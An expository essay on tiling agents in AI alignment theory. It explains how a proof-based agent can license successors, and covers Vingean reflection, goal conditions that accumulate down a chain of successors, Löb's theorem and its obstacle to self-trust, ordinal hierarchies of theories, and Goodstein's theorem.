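If A1 did trace the program, both of its difficulties would disappear. Suppose it proves that A0 will write 2 and 6. A1 can then add and multiply those numbers to prove Ā0 → G directly. It doesn't need the fallback, because it has proved that A0 will act, and it doesn't need to trust A0's proofs, because it has checked the result without them. A1's theory could then be the same as A0's, or A0 could have chosen its numbers arbitrarily. But A1 would also lose most of its reason for building A0, since it could write 2 and 6 itself. A predictable successor is worth building only if it can do something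 its parent physically can't, such as reach a register that A1 can't.

In the formal version of the principle, the parent may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers ("for every" and "there is"). Arbital extends the rule to what the successor senses and what goes on inside it. The derivation satisfies the extended rule. Every b in it falls under a ∀ or an ∃, and the proof that A0 finds falls under the "there is" implicit in □0. A1 therefore doesn't name the action that A0 will choose or the reasoning behind it. A0 has no sensors, so the part of the rule about sensing doesn't apply.

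Because of the quantifiers, the derivation doesn't grow with the number of options. If each register can hold any number of up to ten digits, A0 has 10<sup>20</sup> ways to fill the pair, but A1's argument still takes six lines. The principle has to apply to the whole argument, not just its conclusion, because A1 could also prove "every action that A0 takes achieves the goal" by tracing the program, finding the one action that A0 takes and checking it. The conclusion would have the right quantifier, but A1 would have reached it by predicting its successor's action.

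Assigning probabilities to moves has a similar problem. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* asks for a probability for each of Deep Blue's possible next moves. A careful spectator could give well-calibrated ones, so that moves rated at 30% are played about 30% of the time. But a player who picked moves at random with those probabilities would sometimes agree with Deep Blue and sometimes blunder, and would lose games that Deep Blue wins. The spectator's confidence in Deep Blue must therefore also depend on knowing what the machine is searching for, which the move-by-move probabilities leave out.

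Proofs let A1 know something useful about A0's actions without knowing the actions themselves. Standard decision theory has no good way to represent that knowledge. *Embedded Agency* explains that the classical Bayesian theory assumes an agent that has already worked out every logical consequence of what it knows, and such an agent could deduce Deep Blue's next move from its program. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act only on formal proofs, but according to MIRI, they still considered proof the best formal model available in 2015 of reasoning about a successor in abstract terms.

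### What A1 has to verify by inspection

The whole derivation depends on A1 knowing that A0 acts only on proof, and A1 gets this by reading A0's program. The program might repeat these steps:

1. Search: propose an action b and a list of sentences that might be a proof.
2. Check: confirm that the list is a valid proof from A0's axioms.
3. Act: if the list passes the check and ends with b̄ → G, take action b. Otherwise, return to the search.

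A1 has to understand the check and the step that acts, both of which can be short. It can mostly ignore how the search works, because the check will reject bad proofs whether they come from brute-force enumeration or a neural network that nobody understands. But A1 must also prove that the search can't bypass the check, for instance by writing to the registers directly or overwriting the checking code in memory. Separating the search from the check makes the Vingean principle workable, because A0 can be much better than A1 at finding proofs while A1 examines only the part that accepts or rejects them.

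Rice's theorem implies that no parent can sort all possible successors into safe and unsafe, but this does not rule out licensing some of them. The theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a successor is safe if it eventually writes 3 and 5. Given any program P with no access to the registers, one can easily construct a successor that runs P and then writes 3 and 5 if P stops. A parent that could sort all successors could therefore tell whether any such program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

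But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff let the parent, A1, consider only designs that it can understand, so it doesn't have to judge every possible design. Similarly, a programmer can't determine in general whether a program multiplies two numbers correctly, but can write one that provably does.

The restriction makes A1 reject some safe successors. Consider one that searches for a contradiction in A1's axioms and writes 3 and 5 if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, this successor will never write anything. A1 can't prove that without proving its own consistency, so it can't license the successor by this reasoning. Rejecting this design loses little, but it would be a greater loss if A1 had to reject a fast program that skips the proofs and happens always to be right.

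AI systems that write provably correct software sometimes make a similar trade. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 43 software projects and asked them to write the code and prove that it had certain properties. The proofs were in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In five of the attempts, the agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 required properties for these replacements, but only 201 when they had to keep the original algorithms.

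In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged that the theorem-proving software of the time couldn't prove this kind of fact about a program without human help. Machines have become far better at formal proof since then. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working under the company's staff, wrote a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The theorem's original proof fills about 15,000 pages. But this result is in pure mathematics, and Ye and colleagues point out that proofs about programs are structured differently, because the reasoning has to follow what the code does when it runs.

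Proofs about programs have improved as well. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is closer to what A1 needs, because the machine executes compiled code. In Ye and colleagues' tests earlier that year, which allowed 90 minutes per project, the best agent proved about 87% of the individual properties but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. The number of finished projects matters more for a parent like A1, because a single unguarded route to the registers would let A0 act without a proof.

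A finished proof also shows only that a program meets its specification. Ye and colleagues had people review every specification in their benchmark, but the reviewers missed several errors that formal proofs exposed. A1 could make such an error in its list of A0's possible actions. Suppose the list leaves out a maintenance command that resets the left register to 1. A1 could correctly prove that A0 takes no listed action without a proof, but A0 could still run the command, leave 1 and 0 in the registers and lose the $1000.

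## Three generations, and what it means for a design to tile

A1 can license A0, but this doesn't show that the method will keep working. A1 needed a looser rule than A0's, and an agent that builds A1 might need an even looser one. After enough generations the rule might allow anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore consider a third agent, A2, that can build A1, which can then build A0.

### A2's argument about A1

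A2 has the same goal G as the others. Like A1, it may act only if it has concluded that the action leads to the fallback or the goal. Its theory is stronger than A1's in the way that A1's is stronger than A0's, so it proves A1's axioms and soundness schema.

The letter c stands for any action open to A1, including building A0. □1 means that a proof from A1's axioms exists, and Ā1 is the sentence "A2 builds A1". A2 supposes that it builds A1 and then leaves the registers alone. A line marked "copy" in the table matches the one in A1's argument about A0, except for the agent's number and the letter for its actions.

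| Line | A2's argument about A1 | Compared with A1's argument about A0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀c: c̄ → □1⌜c̄ → (∅ ∨ G)⌝ | "∅ ∨ G" replaces "G" |
| 2 | □1⌜φ⌝ → φ, for every sentence φ | Copy |
| 3 | ∀c: □1⌜c̄ → (∅ ∨ G)⌝ → (c̄ → (∅ ∨ G)) | "∅ ∨ G" replaces "G" |
| 4 | ∀c: c̄ → (∅ ∨ G) | "∅ ∨ G" replaces "G" |
| 5 | ¬(∃c: c̄) → ∅ | Copy |
| 6 | Ā1 → (∅ ∨ G) | Copy |

A2 gets line 1 by reading A1's program and line 2 from its own stronger theory. The other lines follow as before.

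Line 6 again covers the case where the successor acts and the case where it never does. When A1 reasoned about A0, these cases gave G and ∅, which A1 had to join into the weaker statement "∅ or G". A2 joins "∅ or G" with ∅, which gives "∅ or G" again, so the rule loosens only once. A3 can license A2 by the same argument with 2 in place of 1, and then all six lines are copies.

A0 doesn't appear in the argument, since building A0 is only one of the actions that c covers. A1 might build A0, write 2 and 6 itself or do nothing, and A2 doesn't need to know which. A2 also doesn't need to repeat A1's reasoning about A0, because line 2 already covers every proof from A1's axioms. All A2 knows about the payoff is that it will be $20 or $0.

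This guarantee doesn't weaken as the chain gets longer. If the axioms are true at every level, A100 can prove as much about building A99 as A2 can about building A1. But the chance of success can fall as the chain gets longer. If each generation has an independent 10% chance of giving up, a chain of ten reaches the goal only about 35% of the time and otherwise leaves the registers untouched.

A1 does not repeat A0's design, because the criterion changes from "achieves G" to "achieves ∅ or G". An agent with A0's strict rule could build another agent with that rule only if it could prove that the second agent would succeed. As A1 found, the second agent's rule doesn't supply that proof.

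But A0 doesn't need the strict rule. If it used A1's rule instead, it could write 0 and 0 over the zeros already in the registers, which is pointless but harmless, and it still could not write 3 and 5. The same criterion would then hold at every level of the chain.

### What has to repeat

A design tiles if an agent of that design can license a successor of the same or nearly the same design, generation after generation. The word comes from floor tiles. Yudkowsky, in *Tiling agents theory*, describes agents that build successors "very similar to themselves", like a shape that repeats across a plane. His announcement of the 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, called the idea a "self-reproducing decision pattern" and included the goal in what reproduces. (Demski and colleagues later used the word for any property that agents maintain over time.)

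Here is how far the three steps of the chain fit the definition, with A0 keeping its original strict rule:

| | A1 builds A0 | A2 builds A1 | A3 builds A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal condition | Same | Same | Same |
| Criterion | Successor's is stricter | Same | Same |
| Architecture: no action without a proof | Same | Same | Same |
| Argument that licenses the successor | First use | Three lines change | Every line is a copy |
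| Theory | Successor's is weaker | Successor's is weaker | Successor's is weaker |

For a design to tile, the licensing argument has to repeat along with the agents. If A3 needed a new idea to license A2, and A4 needed another to license A3, nobody could say in advance that the series would continue. A3's argument is A2's with the numbers changed, so checking one step also checks the pattern for all the later ones.

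Much else can differ between parent and successor, such as hardware, speed, memory and available actions. Their architectures need to match only in the respect that the argument uses. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, proves a similar result for agents that weigh expected utility. In his result, the two agents share a utility function, but the successor doesn't need exactly its parent's architecture. The parent must be able to prove that whenever the successor departs from its default action, a proof exists that the departure is worthwhile.

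The part of an agent that proposes actions can be left unverified if a proof checker has to approve each action before the agent takes it, as in A0's program. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call the part that proposes actions the suggester, and their agent takes a default action whenever the check fails.

Each successor still uses a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares give such a chain of theories, starting with standard set theory as T0. Each later theory adds the soundness schema of the one before it. An agent that uses T7 can license a successor that uses T6, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is left with T0, and the argument can't justify an eighth. So this sequence of agents tiles in its goal, criterion, architecture and reasoning, but it doesn't meet the full definition because it can't continue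 indefinitely.

### Why small changes matter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted repetition because most of a self-improving AI's changes to itself should leave most of it unchanged. They thought it would be odd to study agents that could make only drastic changes. Fallenstein and Soares likewise expect such an AI to modify itself regularly while usually keeping most of its architecture.

Suppose A2 finds a way to double the speed of its proof search. It can treat the faster version as a successor, A1, that differs from it in one routine. If the design tiles, A2 has to check only that the new routine can't bypass the proof checker, and the rest of the licensing argument carries over. The proof takes little work because the change is small. If the design doesn't tile, the same improvement might force A2 to adopt a different rule for action or a different goal, and the extra speed might not justify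 that change.

The chain of shrinking theories fails this test in one respect. Even a one-line improvement uses up one of the seven rewrites and requires the new version to use a weaker mathematical theory than the old one.

The 2013 draft compares self-modification to attaching stronger arms in order to lift paving stones for a road. One reader of the draft doubted that small steps were the right model, since someone who wanted longer arms could grow a new pair in a laboratory and swap them in, instead of grafting on slivers of tissue one at a time. The reply was that some changes will be large and others small, and that it would be better not to need a special rule for the small ones. This seems right, and the formalism doesn't require small steps. A2 could replace its whole search procedure at once, so long as the proof checker still controls what the new version does. The aim was to avoid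 a large change to the agent's mathematics or goals that the agent makes only because the method leaves it no choice.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while it is running. Each change must come with a proof in Lean that it is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that whatever worked before still gives the same result. One accepted change lets a number at the front of a list multiply the rest, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The interpreter rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

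The interpreter has several levels, and each proof check applies a standard stored one level above it. A program can change that standard too, but only by passing the check one level up. This is a little like A2 judging A1, which judges A0. But Amin's standard concerns how an interpreter behaves, which the interpreter's own code determines. A2's standard concerns the outcome of everything its successor does, so A2 also needs true axioms about the world in which the successor acts.

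### Permission, preference and copying

The 2013 criterion determines which successors an agent may build, but not which of them it would prefer to build, and it doesn't require the successor to be a copy of the agent. When people say that an agent "preserves its goals" under self-modification, they may be referring to permission, preference or copying.

A1 could license an endless loop as readily as a working A0, and A2 is no more selective. Although A2 prefers outcomes that satisfy G, nothing in the criterion makes it act on that preference by building a successor that looks for an answer.

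There is an older argument about preference. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces it at least to Schmidhuber in 2007 and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro in 2008. They argued that an agent should not want to change its utility function, the measure it uses to rank outcomes. A future self with a different utility function would pursue different things, and the agent would judge the result by its present one and find it worse. According to the review, the argument holds under three assumptions:

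- The agent models possible futures and evaluates them by its current utility function.
- It can predict how changing itself will affect what it does later.
- Its utility function doesn't itself favor the change.

A model-free learner, which learns from rewards without building a model of the world, doesn't meet the first of these assumptions. Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of actions, doesn't meet the second.

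The 2013 agents don't meet the first assumption either, because they don't compare futures. The argument about preference therefore gives no reason to expect A2 to keep its goal unchanged.

Building a successor is also different from copying. A parent usually builds a successor for the chance to make something better than itself, and a faster successor, for example, is not an exact copy. The method used in this chain also doesn't let A2 license an exact copy of itself, because the copy would have A2's own axioms and A2 can prove the soundness schema only for weaker ones.

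A parent may also set out to build one program and end up with another. Soares requires the parent to prove that the machine it writes to will run the intended program. He then relaxes this requirement, because cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents might interfere. In the relaxed version, the parent proves that trying to install the successor is at least as good on average as its own default action, counting failed attempts. A2 can't use this relaxation, because its criterion doesn't use averages. If its axioms leave open even a one-in-a-billion chance that a faulty A1 will write 3 and 5, A2 can't prove "∅ or G" and so isn't allowed to build A1. The model avoids this difficulty by assuming a closed, deterministic world.

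### A successor that demands something extra

The difference between permission and preference matters most when the successor's goal differs slightly from the parent's. Suppose A1 considers a version of A0 that acts only after proving that an action achieves both G and a further condition B, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call a "barnacle".

In the earlier notation, this successor's rule is b̄ → □0⌜b̄ → (G ∧ B)⌝, where ∧ means "and". A1 trusts A0's axioms, so it concludes that any action A0 takes achieves both G and B, and therefore G. If A0 never acts, the result is the fallback. A1 has again proved "∅ or G", so it may build this successor even though nothing requires B.

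With the registers, B could be any of these:

| Extra condition B | What the successor may write | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The left register holds the smaller number | 2 and 6, but not 6 and 2 | $20 or $0 |
| The left register holds an odd number | Nothing | $0 |
| A third register holds 7 | 2 and 6 in either order, and 7 in the third | $20 or $0 |

The first condition does no harm because it leaves one correct answer. The second makes success impossible, because neither 2 nor 6 is odd, and the successor will search until it runs out of time. The successor cannot lose the $1000 in either case, because B only adds to what it must prove before it acts.

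The third condition is more worrying. The register task didn't include a third register, which might hold somebody else's data. The fallback protects that data if it counts as important, but an outcome that satisfies G meets A1's criterion whatever else happens. An ordinary A0 could also overwrite the third register on its way to G, but it wouldn't need to, whereas this successor can't reach G without overwriting it. A1 has approved an agent that works toward something A1 doesn't care about, and this agent meets the criterion just as well as one that wants only G.

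Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found this disturbing in a model of agents that are supposed to keep their goals. The guarantee about G still holds, but the parent no longer has any assurance that its successor wants exactly what the parent wants.

An added condition is also hard to remove. Suppose A3's goal is only G, but it builds an A2 whose goal is "G and B". A2 may build an agent only after proving that the outcome will be the fallback or "G and B". To build a successor whose goal is only G, A2 would have to show in some other way that B will hold. It usually can't, so B passes down the chain. A2 can still license successors with further conditions, because "G and B and C" implies "G and B", so the goal can keep narrowing over the generations.

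Two conditions that are harmless separately can be impossible to satisfy together with the goal. Let B be "the left register holds the smaller number", which leaves the answer 2 and 6. Let C be "the right register holds 2", which leaves 6 and 2. An A2 that demands G and B may license an A1 that demands G, B and C, and no pair of numbers satisfies all three. Every agent from A1 down will then do nothing useful, although each parent followed its criterion correctly.

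A designer could forbid such additions by letting an agent build only successors with exactly its own goal, but that rule would also exclude some useful successors. For example, a helper that always puts the smaller number on the left has half as many pairs to search and still earns the $20. To accept this helper and reject the one that overwrites the third register, a parent would have to weigh the benefits of each extra condition against its drawbacks, which it can't do with a criterion that only checks for "∅ or G".

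## A successor with the same axioms, and Löb's theorem

A chain of agents with ever weaker theories has to end, so the obvious remedy is to let every agent keep the same theory. Suppose that A1 and A0 both reason from a theory T, which contains PA and some true axioms about the registers. Write □⌜φ⌝ for "T proves φ". A1 supposes that it builds A0 and tries to repeat the argument that worked for a weaker successor:

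1. ∀b: b̄ → □⌜b̄ → G⌝. If A0 takes an action, T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. ∀b: □⌜b̄ → G⌝ → (b̄ → G). If T proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does.
3. ∀b: b̄ → G. Any action that A0 takes achieves the goal.

A1 still gets line 1 by reading A0's program, and line 3 still follows from the other two. The argument fails at line 2, the step from "A0 proved that b achieves G" to "b achieves G". A1 used to get this step from its extra axioms. Now it would have to prove, in T, that whatever T proves about A0's actions is true.

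Some instances of line 2 are easy to prove, such as the one for writing 2 and 6, because T proves outright that this action achieves the goal. Instances for wrong answers are harder. Let c be the action of writing 3 and 5. T proves that c makes G false, so the instance for c amounts to "if T proves c̄ → G, then A0 will not write 3 and 5". This is true because T's axioms are true. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove this instance only if T also proves c̄ → G. Since T proves that c makes G false, it would then also prove that A0 never writes 3 and 5. A1 might find such a proof by tracing A0's program to the end, but it would then be predicting what its successor does instead of trusting it.

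Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. A parent can't use the direct route to license a successor that shares its theory.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. For any theory T of the ordinary kind that contains PA:

If T ⊢ □⌜φ⌝ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if L is provable, then φ". L can refer to itself through its code number. It resembles the puzzle sentence "If this sentence is true, then the Moon is made of cheese." Suppose the puzzle sentence is true. Then its condition holds, so the Moon is made of cheese. This shows that if the sentence is true, the Moon is made of cheese. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and the Moon is made of cheese.

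L concerns provability, and T can't generally infer φ from "φ is provable", so L doesn't lead straight to this absurdity. The premise of Löb's theorem allows that inference for one particular φ, and the puzzle's reasoning then works. The proof, with corner quotes omitted, is as follows.

| Step | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | The definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Step 1 is a theorem, and T proves that its theorems are provable |
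| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | If an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | The same rule again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Steps 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The premise of the theorem |
| 8 | □L → φ | Steps 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Step 8 is equivalent to L |
| 10 | □L | Step 9 is a theorem, so T proves that it is provable |
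| 11 | φ | Steps 8 and 10 |

Apart from L itself, the proof uses only ordinary logic, the three conditions on provability and, at step 7, the premise.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 0′. As with PA, the sentence □⌜0 = 0′⌝ → 0 = 0′ is equivalent in T to the consistency of T. If T proved this sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 0′. So a consistent T can't prove its own consistency.

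Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □⌜φ⌝ → φ. Then the theory obtained by adding "not φ" to T's axioms proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding "not φ" produces no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent, so T proves φ.

### Using a proof and trusting one in advance

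Löb's theorem allows an agent to believe its own proofs. If A0 sends A1 a finished proof that writing 2 and 6 achieves the goal, A1 can check each line and then has its own proof. But A1 can't prove in advance that any proof A0 finds will have a true conclusion. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper on heuristic arguments, explains that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

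*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a reply to the tiling draft, shows how awkward this is. A machine builds an assistant to look for proofs, and both use the same theory. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs before it may act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within the theory, but it can conclude from the report only that the sentence is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

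The same thing can happen without an assistant. The machine might find a short proof that the sentence is provable, along with a procedure for writing out the full proof, which is too long for any computer to write. It has then proved what it would conclude with enough time, but it still can't act on that conclusion.

Weaver suggests that one way to live with the restriction is to let the second agent think but not act. The first agent would then approve each action. This suits an assistant in the same room, but not a successor that has to act quickly or far away, or one that replaces its parent.

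### Paying for trust with weaker theories

The earlier chain of agents avoided the obstacle because each parent used a stronger theory than its successor. Let T+1 be T plus the axioms that T is sound, stated generally enough to cover every action at once: for every number k, if T proves that k has a property, then k has it. T+2 adds the same axioms about T+1, and so on. In a chain that starts at T+n, each successor uses the next weaker theory, until the chain ends at T.

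Starting the countdown at infinity does not prevent it from ending. Let T+ω combine the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. An agent that uses T+ω can prove the soundness of T+n for any n. But it has to choose some n for its successor, and from then on only n further generations are possible. An agent that uses T+ω+1 can license a successor that uses T+ω, and that successor faces the same choice. The labels 0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω+1 and so on are ordinals, numbers that continue the count past infinity. Each generation moves to a smaller ordinal, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps.

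A chain of a million or a billion generations might be enough for any real machine, and the difference between T+1,000,000 and T+999,999 would rarely matter. The main objection is that the countdown does not serve any of the agent's goals.

Elementary arithmetic, near the bottom of the hierarchy, allows proof by induction only for very simple properties, while PA allows it for every property its language can express. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (Frittaion, 2022) explains that adding the soundness axioms to elementary arithmetic gives exactly PA. Suppose a property holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next. For any particular n, elementary arithmetic can prove that n has the property by taking n steps up from 0. The soundness axioms turn "for every n, there is a proof" into "for every n, it is true", which is induction. So a parent that reasons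 in PA can license a successor that reasons in elementary arithmetic, but the successor loses most of induction.

### Goodstein's theorem as an example

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrated the loss one level higher, between PA+1 and PA, with Reuben Goodstein's 1944 theorem. Their draft marks the claim that PA+1 can prove this theorem as unchecked.

To form a Goodstein sequence, write a number in base 2, including any exponents. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Here is how the sequence from 4 begins:

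| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω<sup>ω</sup> |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow for an extremely long time, but Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Rathjen's *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (2014) sets out the proof, which uses the last column. Changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Since a decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, the Goodstein sequence must stop, and it can stop only at 0. Starting from 4, the number of steps needed has more than 121 million digits. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA can't prove the theorem.

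The unchecked claim is correct for the general form of the soundness axioms. Frittaion cites Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy's result that adding these axioms to PA has the same effect as adding induction along the ordinals up to ε<sub>0</sub>. All the ordinals that Goodstein sequences produce lie below ε<sub>0</sub>, so PA+1 can carry out the proof. A theorem in *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) confirms this in another way. It covers a wider class of Goodstein sequences, in which the base can rise faster, and shows that PA can prove that "all these sequences reach 0" is equivalent to "PA is 1-consistent". A theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that a search will succeed, the search does succeed. The soundness axioms imply that PA is 1-consistent.

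The claim would be false if PA+1 added only the separate sentences □⌜φ⌝ → φ, one for each complete sentence φ. Each of these either adds nothing, because PA already proves φ, or follows from the true statement "no number codes a proof of φ". Suppose PA could prove Goodstein's theorem with the help of a few of these true statements. Consider a search that runs the Goodstein sequence while looking for any proof that those statements rule out, and stops when the sequence reaches 0 or it finds such a proof. PA alone could then prove that this search always stops. No such proof exists, so the search stops only when the sequence reaches 0. But Rathjen explains that the running times of Goodstein sequences grow too fast for PA to prove that any search this slow always stops.

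One example is a program that takes any number, runs its Goodstein sequence down to 0 and then writes 2 and 6 in the registers. If there is no deadline, an agent that uses PA+1 can prove that the program achieves G for every number. A successor that uses PA can't prove this general statement, so it would have to reject a program that its parent could have run. Few practical tasks depend on Goodstein's theorem, but the example shows that the successor can prove less than its parent.

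### Chains that do not end

The argument from ordinals covers only chains that descend from T+n to T+(n−1) and so on. Some other sequence of theories might never end. Whether one can continue forever depends on how much each theory has to prove about the next, and Łełyk and Walsh (2025) review the known results in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*.

If each theory only has to prove that the next is consistent, the series can be infinite even when all the theories are true and a program can list them. That doesn't help A1, because a consistent successor can still act on falsehoods. But if each theory has to prove the soundness axioms for the next, no program can list an infinite series of true theories. This follows from a theorem of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh about 2-consistency, which is only part of soundness. Albert Visser constructed an infinite series in which each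 theory proves every soundness axiom for the next. His theories are consistent but not 1-consistent, so an agent that used one might wait for the result of a search that never stops.

A parent with simple goals can get around the obstacle from Löb's theorem. A program can list an infinite series of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. In a 1-consistent theory, every theorem of the form "for every input, this program stops with the right answer" is true. Such a series would be enough for a parent whose successor only has to write numbers in registers.

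But the loophole conflicts with the purpose of tiling, which was to make a check of one step in the chain cover the later steps too. A theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay implies that if the theories all extend PA, PA can't prove that each one proves the next one consistent. Each parent could license its successor, but nobody reasoning in PA could verify that the chain continues. Łełyk and Walsh note that the known infinite series of such theories generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks.

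### What a solution would have to provide

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff listed four properties that they wanted from a solution:

- **Trust that stays above a floor.** The chain of agents can continue indefinitely, and every parent trusts its successor's reasoning in at least some fixed base theory.
- **Coherent belief in general statements.** If an agent proves that it can prove "n has this property" for every n, it also believes that every n has the property.
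- **Self-trust on reflection.** An agent that proves it would conclude φ can rely on φ without first working through the proof.
- **Equal treatment of provers.** An agent gives a proof found by a reliable machine in its environment the same weight as a proof it finds itself.

The T+n hierarchy doesn't provide the first of these, because it runs out of levels. The demand for equal treatment comes from the naturalistic principle, which applies the same rule to building or modifying an agent as to any other action. An agent's own proof search is a physical process, and it would be strange for the agent to rely on that process in itself but not on an identical one elsewhere. Weaver's machine and assistant fail the test of equal treatment, and the machine that can't write out its long proof fails the test of self-trust.

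Weaver proves that no consistent theory T of the ordinary kind can have coherent belief in general statements as a rule about what it proves. Under this rule, if T proves that, for every n, T proves n has some property, then T also proves that every n has it. Let the property be "n does not code a proof in T that 0 = 1". T proves that each n provably has this property, by considering two cases. Either n does not code such a proof, which a finite calculation confirms, or it does, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything. With the rule, T would then prove that every n has the property. This would be a proof in T of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

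The proof doesn't rule out the aim behind the property. An agent could act on "for every n, I can prove it", even though it can't infer "for every n, it is true". This changes the action criterion but not the theory.

### What the obstacle shows about real AI

People accept Löb's theorem but disagree about whether it matters for AI. In June 2013, a commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* saw the formalism as one model among perhaps ten billion, and expected the first general AI to resemble a human mind, with many specialized parts that interact. The commenter thought that narrowing down the possibilities would take experiments, just as a bridge builder who finds that a material is too weak can rule out every design that uses it. Yudkowsky replied that every computer program is unique too, yet the ideas behind programs carry over from one to the next.

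His comparison with chess, where a perfect player with unlimited computing power comes before a real one, is partly apt. Even an agent with infinite computing power couldn't prove the soundness of its own theory, so faster hardware won't remove the obstacle. But Deep Blue plays by the same rules as a perfect chess program, and the commenter doubted that a real AI would reason from a fixed list of axioms as the idealized agent does.

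A designer who calls A1 safe because it acts only on proofs is assuming that whatever T proves is true, but A1 can't use the same argument about an exact copy of itself. If the argument is good enough for the designer, the model is missing some legitimate way of reasoning. This seems to me the best reason to study the obstacle, and it holds even if nobody builds A1.

Other critics questioned the need for proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a book about AI agents, calls logical certainty an illusion, because an agent that proves things about its environment must still assume how probable different environments are. In the 2013 thread, a graduate student in machine learning doubted that an AI could, or needed to, prove its self-modifications safe. The student proposed using martingales, an idea from probability theory, to keep risks from accumulating.

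Suppose each version of an AI has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means an irreversible catastrophe. A rewrite may raise or lower the score, but must not lower it on average. Then an AI that starts at 0.95 has at least a 95% chance of never reaching 0, however many rewrites it makes. This answers the argument that small independent risks must eventually add up to disaster. But another commenter pointed out that it mostly restates the aim. Nobody had said what the score would measure, or how an AI could tell that a rewrite would not lower it on average.

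Löb's theorem might also not apply to reasoning that falls short of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a hypothetical estimator that revises its estimate of a quantity as it receives arguments. If it learns that a good argument for a larger value exists, it could raise its estimate immediately, without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out. But nobody had built such an estimator, and the paper acknowledges that the idea is hard to investigate without a clearer understanding of how one would work.

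*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says the obstacle forbids a self-improving system from fully certifying its successor, so the paper's design requires only approximate trust over a limited period. "Forbids" is too strong in general, because A1 can fully certify a successor with a weaker theory, and it can certify one with the same theory if it can trace what the successor will do.

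### Logics of belief that avoid the theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem works for any reading of the box that satisfies the three conditions, as long as the language contains a sentence like L. Logicians who study belief read □φ as "the agent believes φ". The conditions then mean that the agent believes every theorem, believes what follows from its beliefs, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it believes it. The last condition is called positive introspection.

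Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the standard logic of belief satisfies all three conditions and also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. An agent that can consider sentences about its own beliefs will then believe a contradiction, by Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, so that step 5 of the proof fails, and replaces it with a weaker axiom called Reasonable Belief, which says that an agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ. A still weaker version requires only that the agent doesn't know that it fails to know φ.

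An agent that acts on formal proofs can't avoid the problem by dropping positive introspection. Positive introspection holds for provability in PA because checking a proof is a calculation, and PA can carry out calculations. Dropping it means replacing proof with a looser kind of belief. Ahrenbach accepts this and presents his logics as models of humanlike agents with incomplete information, to complement work on agents that reason by proof.

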